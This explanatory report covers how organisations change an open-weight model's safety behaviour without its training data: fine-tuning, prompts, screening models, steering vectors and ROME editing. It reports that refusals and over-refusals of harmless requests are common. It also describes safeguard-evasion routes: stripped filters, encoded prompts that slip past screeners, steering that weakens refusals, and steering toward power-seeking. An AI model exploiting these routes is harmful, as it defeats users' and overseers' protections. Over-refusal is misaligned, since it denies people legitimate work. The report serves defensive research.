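# Changing an AI model's safety behaviour without access to its training data

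## Who changes a model without having seen its training data, and what do they have instead?

Most organisations that use a large language model did not train it. Many still change it, often to make it safer, without having seen the text it learned from. This report calls a person or organisation that does this a downstream modifier, or modifier for short. The original developer is the organisation that trained the model and holds its training data. Changes range from adding an instruction at the start of every conversation to rewriting the model's internals, and the missing data matters more for some changes than for others.

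A hospital might download a model to summarise patient letters and answer staff questions, and run it on its own machines so that patient records stay in the building. In trials, the model answers questions about drug doses fluently but sometimes wrongly. The hospital wants it to refer those questions to a pharmacist instead, while still summarising letters, which often mention doses. The hospital's engineers have the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, but they do not know which medical texts it learned from or whether the developer ever trained it to decline such questions.

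### What the hospital has downloaded

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, and the download usually doesn't include the training data. When someone types a question, the software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer combines its weights with the numbers from the previous layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model processes that input, whereas the weights stay the same between questions.

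Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token across a corpus that now runs to trillions of tokens, and learns grammar, facts and a good deal of pharmacology. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of examples and graded answers to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Refusal is therefore a learned habit, and the weights file contains no rule about dosage that an engineer could switch on.

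*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. The hospital would therefore probably find it easier to teach the model to decline dosage questions than to remove its knowledge of doses. A model without that knowledge might also summarise the letters badly.

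The usual tool for such teaching is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but this takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small addition, called the adapter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, the adapter might supply two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), and the model then computes with W + BA. W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which suits a hospital that may want to undo its change.

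### Three levels of access

Many organisations have no access to a model's weights or activations. They send text to a model on someone else's servers and receive text back. They can write standing instructions, choose which documents to attach to a question, and filter the inputs and outputs. The hospital could instruct the model to refer dosage questions to the pharmacy, and perhaps use a second program to block any reply that contains a dose. But the provider may replace the model. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm. Anyone who had fitted instructions or filters to GPT-4o had reason to test them again after each change.

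A customer of a fine-tuning service has somewhat more control. The hospital would upload example conversations, such as several hundred dosage questions paired with the referral it wants the model to give, and the provider would train on them and host the result. Training changes the weights or an adapter, but the customer normally sees neither and has to judge the new model by its answers. The provider chooses which models and training methods to offer, and it can reject a dataset.

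Holding the weights removes these limits. The hospital can train on whatever it likes, read and alter activations while the model runs, calculate edits to specific weights, and compare the file before and after a change. Nobody else can update or withdraw its copy. Everybody else with the file has the same freedom. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable any filter released with an open-weight model, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. The hospital's own filter works because the hospital controls the machine, but if it published its safer version, anyone who downloaded it could leave the filter out.

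It is difficult to count who holds a model's weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month from the repository Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, but a download may be an automated system fetching the same file again, and the count leaves out copies that circulate elsewhere. The reasons for using open weights are clearer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that users want to train a model for specific tasks and keep proprietary data on systems they control. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, also lists lower cost.

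These organisations do not give up much ability, either. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The size of the lag depends on what one measures. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the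 coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic its revenue.

### What the training data would give a modifier

If the hospital had the training data, it could search for dosage tables, see which were out of date, and find out whether post-training included refusals of medical questions and how they were worded. The engineers don't have the data, so they have to infer all this from the model's answers.

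The data would also supply a retain set, meaning examples of what the model should keep. Methods that remove or suppress something usually train the model away from a forget set (here, dosage advice) while preserving its behaviour on the retain set (letters, translation, ordinary conversation). Damage tends to appear in areas the retain set doesn't cover. A random sample of the original data would have roughly the right breadth, whereas a modifier who assembles a set by hand includes only what they think of.

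Some methods need statistics more than examples. A layer multiplies a list of activations, k, by a weight matrix W. If an engineer changes W by an amount D, the layer's output for that input shifts by Dk. The average squared size of the shift over typical inputs is the trace of DCDᵀ, where C is the average of kkᵀ, a table of how the entries of k vary together. Someone who knows C can look for a D that makes the intended change on one kind of input and alters the layer's output on other inputs as little as possible. The developer can calculate C by running training data through the model. A modifier has to estimate it from other text, and if that text is unlike the inputs the modifier wants to protect, D will be chosen to limit the shift on the wrong inputs.

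The strictest standard for judging whether a removal succeeded is retrain equivalence, which requires the changed model to behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. The original developer could in principle train that second model and compare the two, though the expense makes this unlikely for a large model. The hospital couldn't do this on any budget, because it doesn't have the training data.

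### How much developers disclose

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with the pretraining corpus, the code and intermediate versions of the weights, so anyone modifying OLMo can do all of the above if they can pay for the computing. The institute's Tulu project also publishes its post-training data and methods, but the Tulu 3 models start from Meta's Llama weights, and Meta has not published the pretraining data for those. A weights-only release typically includes just the weights file and a description.

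Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The Commission hopes that firms building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of the data, but the detail is coarse. Providers report the quantity of text only as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 per cent of scraped internet domains by volume, with a lighter requirement for small firms. They need not give the exact mix of sources or identify individual works.

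A provider can fill in this form and reveal very little. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names a single public dataset, Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. In the field for domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. A modifier looking for information about refusals learns that specialised models may have generated training examples for several purposes, including "safety". In August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled and that most had not given the version of Common Crawl they used.

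By the start of December, the same group's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models for which the researchers thought a summary was due but could find none. Its grades for some open-weight models are below.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
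| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | no summary found | no summary found |

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades summaries using 242 questions, which one person scores and another checks. The grades measure how well a provider has completed the template. Bria AI earned 87 per cent for transparency with a summary that describes only licensed data, about which the template requires little information. A provider can therefore earn a good grade even if the people who modify its model will never see the training data.

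Gaps in information about training data also accumulate when one model is built from another. The Polish project SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, partly on Polish and EU legal and administrative text, and Microsoft produced a variant of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Under the European Commission's notice, a modifier whom the Act treats as a provider reports only the data it added and names the model it started from. Any information about the rest would be in the earlier model's summary, which may not exist yet, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. Blankvoort and colleagues found that SmolLM3's summary gave no details of the model it was built from.

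The models the hospital is most likely to choose are among the worst documented. Hedlin names GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen as examples of the capable open-weight models now available, most of which are Chinese. In August the Dublin group could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since joined it, but the tracker does not list GLM, Kimi or Qwen, even among those with missing summaries. Enforcement may help. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Even full compliance would not give a modifier any training examples, because the template does not ask for them.

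California's AB 2013, whose first deadline was 1 January 2026, has much the same limits. According to Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, developers must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data. OpenAI's Californian disclosure groups the data across its systems, so someone modifying a model cannot tie the disclosure to that one model. The text of the law in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* counts fine-tuning as a "substantial modification" when it materially changes what a system does. xAI has sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and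 had published no decision by 28 November, so the disclosure duty stands for now.

### What modifiers use in its place

Disclosures describe the training data, but people who modify a model need examples. They therefore use proxy data, which is public or model-generated text that stands in for the data they cannot see.

Public text is the easiest substitute to get. A sample of web pages or encyclopedia articles can serve as a retain set and as the basis for estimating C. It often resembles the pretraining data tolerably well, since developers pretrain largely on web text. It resembles post-training data much less, because developers commission those examples from professionals or generate them with their own models (OpenAI mentions both in its summary for GPT-6 Astra), and the open web contains little that looks like a model politely declining a request.

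A hospital that changes a model without having seen its training data can use the model's own output as a partial substitute. Before changing anything, it can send the model thousands of ordinary requests, store the replies, and later train the altered version to keep giving them. The replies reflect some of the post-training data, which nobody outside the developer can download. They also contain the model's mistakes, so someone has to remove errors such as wrong doses. The replies cover only the requests that somebody thought to make, so they will probably miss any odd habit, good or bad, that the model has on rare inputs.

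A less obvious resource is the difference between two published versions of a model, one straight from pretraining (the base model) and one after post-training (the instruction-tuned model). The Swiss Apertus family, for example, includes Apertus-8B and Apertus-8B-Instruct. Subtracting the base weights from the instruction-tuned weights gives Δ, the net effect of post-training on every weight. A hospital that had trained the base model further on medical text could then add Δ to the result, in the hope of restoring instruction-following and refusals without any of the developer's examples. This works only to the extent that the two sets of changes don't interfere with each other, which the hospital would have to test. Subtraction also doesn't separate the changes that make the model decline a request from those that make it answer politely or lay out a table.

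## What can be changed without altering the weights?

Someone can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights by putting instructions before the user's text, running a separate filter that blocks some requests and replies, or shifting the model's activations as it runs. Instructions and filters also work with a model on someone else's servers, but shifting activations requires holding the weights or finding a provider that will do it.

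### Written instructions

A system prompt is text that whoever runs the model places before every conversation. A hospital, for example, might use one to tell the model to refer dosage questions to the pharmacist. The model processes the prompt along with the user's words and usually obeys it. Writing one takes minutes and requires no training examples.

Prompting works better than other methods for some tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of making two of Google's Gemma models work a given concept into their answers, and prompting scored highest, ahead of fine-tuning. Prompts seem to do less well at keeping a model within bounds. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) told models to answer one category of question and refuse everything else, and in most categories the prompt worked less well than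 the steering method they were proposing. Nothing in the model enforces an instruction, so a persistent or devious user can sometimes write text that overrides it.

A firmly worded prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often this happened under different safeguards. The model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts with no effective safeguard, and 39 with a prompt that primed it to refuse. With the same priming prompt, it refused 86 per cent of a sample from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions designed to provoke needless refusals. A prompt about one narrow topic should cause fewer needless refusals, but the hospital would still have to check that the model hadn't begun refusing letters that mention a drug.

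### Screening models

A screening model is a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The deployer runs it on each request, each reply or both, and blocks whatever it flags. Meta's Llama Guard models check text against a fixed list of harms. That list would be of little use to the hospital, since a nurse's question about paracetamol isn't harmful in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy the deployer writes, so the hospital could have it flag replies that recommend a dose and pass summaries that only repeat one from a letter.

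In *TRACE*, the broadest recent comparison of screening models, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57 per cent of them unsafe, and gave them to four models, including two altered to stop them refusing. Eighteen screening models then judged the prompts, the final replies and the reasoning written before each reply. The table gives F1 scores for some of the screening models. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were unsafe with the share of unsafe items that were flagged, and a perfect score is 100.

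| Screening model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final replies | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 | balanced on prompts |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | balanced on reasoning and replies |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | misses unsafe text |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 | misses unsafe text |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 | misses unsafe text |
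| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 | blocks safe text |

The newest Llama Guard scored below its predecessor, so someone modifying a system can't assume the latest version is the best. Even the top-scoring models did badly when prompts were disguised in a simple code, with F1 on prompts falling to 15 for gpt-oss-safeguard and to 5 for PolyGuard-8B. Three language models voted on the labels, and people intervened only where the models could not point to supporting text, so Wu, Chen and colleagues may have undercounted mistakes that language models share.

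In one failure case, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. This matters for the hospital because medical advice falls in the same risk category, and a screener that confuses describing with advising could well block a letter summary that lists a patient's tablets. The model was the best of four at identifying the kind of harm in a prompt, but its F1 was only 62. A deployer who wants to handle different kinds of request differently should expect many to be misclassified.

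How often a screener blocks harmless text depends heavily on the kind of text. *PGuard* (2026) reports that variants of its own screener blocked 3.7 to 5.1 per cent of harmless queries and 2.3 to 2.8 per cent of harmless replies in ordinary user traffic. The same family blocked 6 to 15 per cent of queries in test sets of innocent questions that sound alarming. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B each blocked over 98 per cent of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4 per cent of benign clinical queries and ShieldGemma only 1.3 per cent. However, the ShieldGemma models were among the worst over-blockers in the comparison by Wu, Chen and colleagues, so a ranking from one kind of text may not hold for another.

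Rejection rates can differ widely between studies even on the same benchmark. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, or 2.2 per cent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a system with an 8-billion-parameter screener left 35 per cent of a 400-prompt sample unanswered. That count includes refusals by the model behind the screener, and the two studies may have used different parts of OR-Bench. The gap is still wide enough that the hospital would do better to test any candidate on a few thousand of its own letters and questions.

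A general-purpose model asked to judge each exchange can block many harmless ones that a specialised screener would allow. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) reports tests of both on groups of models that debate an answer. The general-purpose judge blocked 17 to 54 per cent of the debates on harmless benchmark questions, depending on the benchmark, which lowered accuracy on a coding benchmark by 24 points. Qwen3Guard-8B, which Alibaba trained for screening, blocked none of the debates.

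Error rates also look worse when harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6 per cent of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1 per cent of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a screener with those rates would catch about 90 of them but also block about 900 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. Adding safeguards makes this worse, because each has its own false alarms. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 56 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of six safeguards, even with the screening model left out.

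### How steering works

Prompts and filters treat the model as a sealed box. Steering works on the activations inside it. The modifier writes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as dosage questions followed by a referral and the same questions followed by an answer. It runs both sets through the model and records the list of activations, h, at a chosen layer. It averages each set and subtracts:

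v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common largely cancels, and v, the steering vector, points from one behaviour towards the other. While the model is in use, the software replaces h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Researchers choose the layer by experiment and usually settle near the middle of the model. Some steer at several layers, with a separate vector for each.

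A toy model with only two activations shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model refers a question to the pharmacist when the first activation is above 3, and cuts its reply short when the second is above 4. The activations average (5, 4) on the hospital's referral examples and (1, 1) on its ordinary answers. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The second entry is nonzero because the referrals happen to be shorter than the ordinary answers, even though the hospital did not ask for brevity.

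| Input | No steering | α = 3 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dosage question | (1, 1): answers | (3.4, 2.8): refers | (5.8, 4.6): refers, reply cut short |
| Stubborn dosage question | (−1, 1): answers | (1.4, 2.8): still answers | (3.8, 4.6): refers, reply cut short |
| Letter to summarise | (−2, 1): full summary | (0.4, 2.8): full summary | (2.8, 4.6): summary cut short |

At α = 3, the vector fixes the easy question and does no visible harm. The harder question needs a larger α, at which the model also truncates letters, which are unrelated to the original complaint. Real models have thousands of unlabelled activations per layer, so a modifier can't identify the unwanted part of v by inspecting it.

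### How reliable steering is

Early work reported average effects, which can hide differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured effects on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They took 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's stated traits or attitudes, and built a steering vector for each set on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each test question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the model preferred the answer that showed the trait. They then fitted a line to preference against strength, where an upward slope meant that the vector worked on that question.

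The slopes varied widely within every set. In several sets, almost half the questions had a downward slope, meaning that the vector reduced the trait it was supposed to add. The toy model can't reproduce this, because there the same push always has the same effect. In a real model, the later layers process the shifted activations together with the rest of the input, which can strengthen or weaken the trait. Some of the variation arose because vectors worked better when the desired answer carried a particular letter, A or B, even though the letters were balanced in the examples. Vectors also tended to weaken when the surrounding prompt changed, and carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for a modifier, who usually wants behaviour that the model doesn't yet show.

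Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering on two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which answered ordinary instructions in free text. This is closer to how people use chatbots than multiple choice is. For each of 500 concepts, they generated 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, and then steered the models as they answered. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any criterion made the overall score zero.

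| Method | Mean score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector learned by training) | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Raising α lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method, much as in the toy model. Prompting had its largest lead on the 9-billion-parameter model, presumably because larger models follow instructions better. The low scores are partly due to the method used to find the vector. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many candidate directions, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got close to the LoRA score with such directions by selecting and labelling them more carefully. Results may also differ for a modifier who wants a model to withhold something, because the test requires the model to mention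 something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The simple vector did much better in the same study at detecting whether a text contained the concept. It ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94 per cent of the time, the best average of any method. Evidently, a direction can detect a concept well even if it works poorly for controlling the model.

### What steering does to safety

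Something like the brevity in the toy example also occurs in real models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, and steered each one they could on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 96 prompts covering six kinds of conversation and took four samples at each of five steering strengths. A judge model then rated every output for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

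Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs tested showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. Steering tended to make a model either more expansive or more terse, whatever the target, and this pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation. Effects often ran one way only. On Gemma-3-4B, a push towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while a push towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The ratings deserve some caution because human raters reproduced the judge model's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours, although a second judge model agreed closely with the first.

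Steering can also affect whether a model refuses requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors built from harmless data, to make models more compliant or to get output in the JSON data format, weakened refusals in Llama and Gemma models, and that attacks on the steered models succeeded up to 99 per cent of the time. A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident while trying only to change its output format.

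The size of the loss varies by model. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over seven attack scenarios.

| Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
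| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Steering, known refusal direction removed from v | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Steering, learned direction removed from v | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The last two rows show attempts at repair. Earlier research had found a direction in the activations that largely governs refusal. One attempt subtracted from v the part that lies along that direction, but this helped only a little. Li and Kasneci then used optimisation to search for a different direction to remove, one that would restore refusals while keeping the intended effect and not adding refusals of harmless requests. In the toy model, this amounts to replacing (0.8, 0.6) with (0.8, 0). At α = 6, both dosage questions would then still get a referral, and the letter would keep its full summary.

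The repair brought harmful compliance back down to about the unsteered level or lower, including under attacks not used in the search. But it also weakened the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B to about three-quarters of its strength when the vector pushed towards the trait. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusals of borderline but harmless questions by up to about four percentage points compared with ordinary steering.

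A popular shortcut is to measure the angle between a new vector and the refusal direction, assuming that a vector at right angles won't affect refusal. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which the angle did predict the damage, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between closeness to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal. Because the evidence is mixed, an angle near 90 degrees doesn't prove that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues offer a better guide to what needs testing. Their method uses only unsteered text, and in the cases where it predicted the largest effects, it correctly forecast whether a behaviour would rise or fall 68 to 78 per cent of the time. The modifier still has to test the steered model's refusals directly.

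### Steering across languages

A vector built from English prompts may not point in the same direction as one built from Zulu prompts. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with political bias. They gave models statements from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, in more than 30 languages. They scored each answer from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian), and found that the political leanings of the models' answers to the same statements varied by language.

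The remedy first aligns each language's activations with the English ones by an orthogonal transformation, which rotates them without stretching them. A single vector pointing from biased towards neutral answers can then be used for every language. The strength of the push is set at each step to γ = γ_max(1 − u), where u is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one next token and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly over all tokens. Confident answers therefore get the largest push, and the aim is to avoid over-correcting balanced ones.

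| Language | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |
| Xhosa | 2.02 | 0.73 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The method shrank the average lean in all 32 languages in the results, to between 31 and 44 per cent of its former size. The margins of error narrowed too, which suggests that answers moved towards the middle and did not merely cancel out. It's less clear that the answers stayed worth reading, because the automatic quality measure was based on length, coherence and variety of words, and a bland answer can do well on these. The steering experiments covered only two 7-billion-parameter models and one questionnaire. Nadeem and colleagues also acknowledge that using English as the reference may carry English-language politics into the other languages.

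### Steering only some inputs

Much of the harm in the toy example comes from steering letters that did not need it. Lee and colleagues made steering conditional on the input. Besides the refusal vector v, they extract a condition vector c from prompts inside and outside a category. For each input, the software measures how closely h lines up with c. If the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, the software adds αv to h, and otherwise it leaves h unchanged. Here c serves as a detector, a task simple vectors did well at in the comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues.

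The condition for harmful requests was built from 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, written by a model and each paired with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset. The refusal vector came from 100 Alpaca instructions combined with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies. The tests used 450 harmful and 500 harmless held-out prompts.

| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
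|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without the switch, the same refusal vector made models refuse harmless prompts as well. Lee and colleagues also built conditions for narrower subjects, such as health consultation, and combined them into rules such as refusing any legal or health question. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside a subject. This worked best for subjects far in meaning from the rest, so hate speech was easier to isolate than legal opinion. The hospital may therefore have trouble separating dosage questions from discharge letters, which share most of their vocabulary.

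The harmless prompts in that test came from an everyday instruction set and were probably easy to tell from harmful ones. Later designs try to intervene more sparingly. *GAPS* (2026) changes each activation only if its current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers only when the model's internal state already leans towards refusal, and then pushes it towards a constructive alternative as well. Its tests show a trade-off that would matter to the hospital, which wants a referral and not a bare refusal. Steering only towards refusal kept harmful content lowest but rarely produced an alternative, while steering only towards alternatives let the most harmful content through. For languages with little training text, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses only well-resourced languages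 to set when to steer and how strongly, and reports that this works for Qwen and Gemma models.

### No training data, and no protection beyond the deployment

A modifier can use these methods without the original training data because they draw on what training has already put into the model. Prompts work because the model has been trained to follow instructions, and a screening model has had its own training. To make a steering vector, the modifier needs only prompts, which they can write or generate, and the activations those prompts produce when the model runs on their own machine. Lee and colleagues found that performance levelled off quickly as they added prompts, and attribute this to the limits of what the model already represents. If a model doesn't distinguish two kinds of request internally, adding contrasting prompts won't create the distinction.

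Because the weights stay the same, these measures protect only the installation that applies them. Anyone who obtains the hospital's copy can leave out the prompt or the vector as easily as the filter. A second hospital wanting the same protection would need exactly the same model, because activations mean different things in different models, as well as the vector, the layer, the value of α and software that applies them. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, solve part of this problem by storing a safety direction as a small patch to the weights. The patch can be distributed with the model, but applying it changes the weights.

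## Can a single fact or association be rewritten?

Suppose national guidance replaces drug A with drug B as the first choice for a condition, and the hospital's model still recommends A. The engineers could attach the new guidance to every relevant question, but then they rely on software to find the right document each time. They could instead use model editing, which makes a calculated change to a few weights to try to alter only this association. The best-known editing methods need both the new fact and C, the table of how a layer's inputs vary together. The hospital can only estimate C.

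### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most later work builds on ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the numbers that represent the subject, and restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came through the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and little came through attention, which brings in information from other tokens.

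ROME therefore treats one feed-forward weight matrix, W, as a store. The key, k, is the list of activations that enters W at the end of the subject's name. The value is the output, Wk, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To get the key for the hospital's condition, an editor runs the model on several short texts that end in the condition's name and averages the activations. Still without changing any weights, the editor then searches for a new value, v, that would make the model continue the prompt with "drug B". A penalty discourages any v that changes how the model completes "[condition] is a", because the edit should not change what the model says the condition is.

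### Where the rest of the change goes

The edit itself is one line of algebra:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′ is the edited matrix, C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column containing the difference between the new and old values, scaled so that W′k equals v. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this form can be used to identify the edited layer and relation.

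Every other key that overlaps with k also receives part of the change. For some other key q, the output shifts by

s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

so s is the share of the edit that spills over to q. The editor can't make s zero for every q, but can choose which keys get the larger shares. C records how common each key direction is, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the edit along common directions and enlarges it along rare ones. Of all the changes that would store v under k, this one has the smallest average squared effect on the layer's other outputs, provided that C is right.

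A example with two-entry keys shows how much depends on that proviso. Let k = (1, 1), and suppose that in ordinary use a key's first entry is large and its second small, with C = diag(4, 1), a table with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1.25. The key (1, 0), which lies along the common direction, receives 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 of the change. If an editor mistakenly estimated C as diag(1, 4), C⁻¹k would be (1, 0.25), and the same key would receive 0.8 of the change.

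| C used for the edit | Share received by (1, 0) | Share received by (0, 1) | Average squared side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: diag(4, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| None: all directions treated alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Wrong: diag(1, 4) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.60 |

The last column is an average over keys that actually follow diag(4, 1), in units of the squared size of v − Wk. All three edits store the new fact perfectly, so testing only that fact would not distinguish them. Using the wrong C does about twice as much damage as using none.

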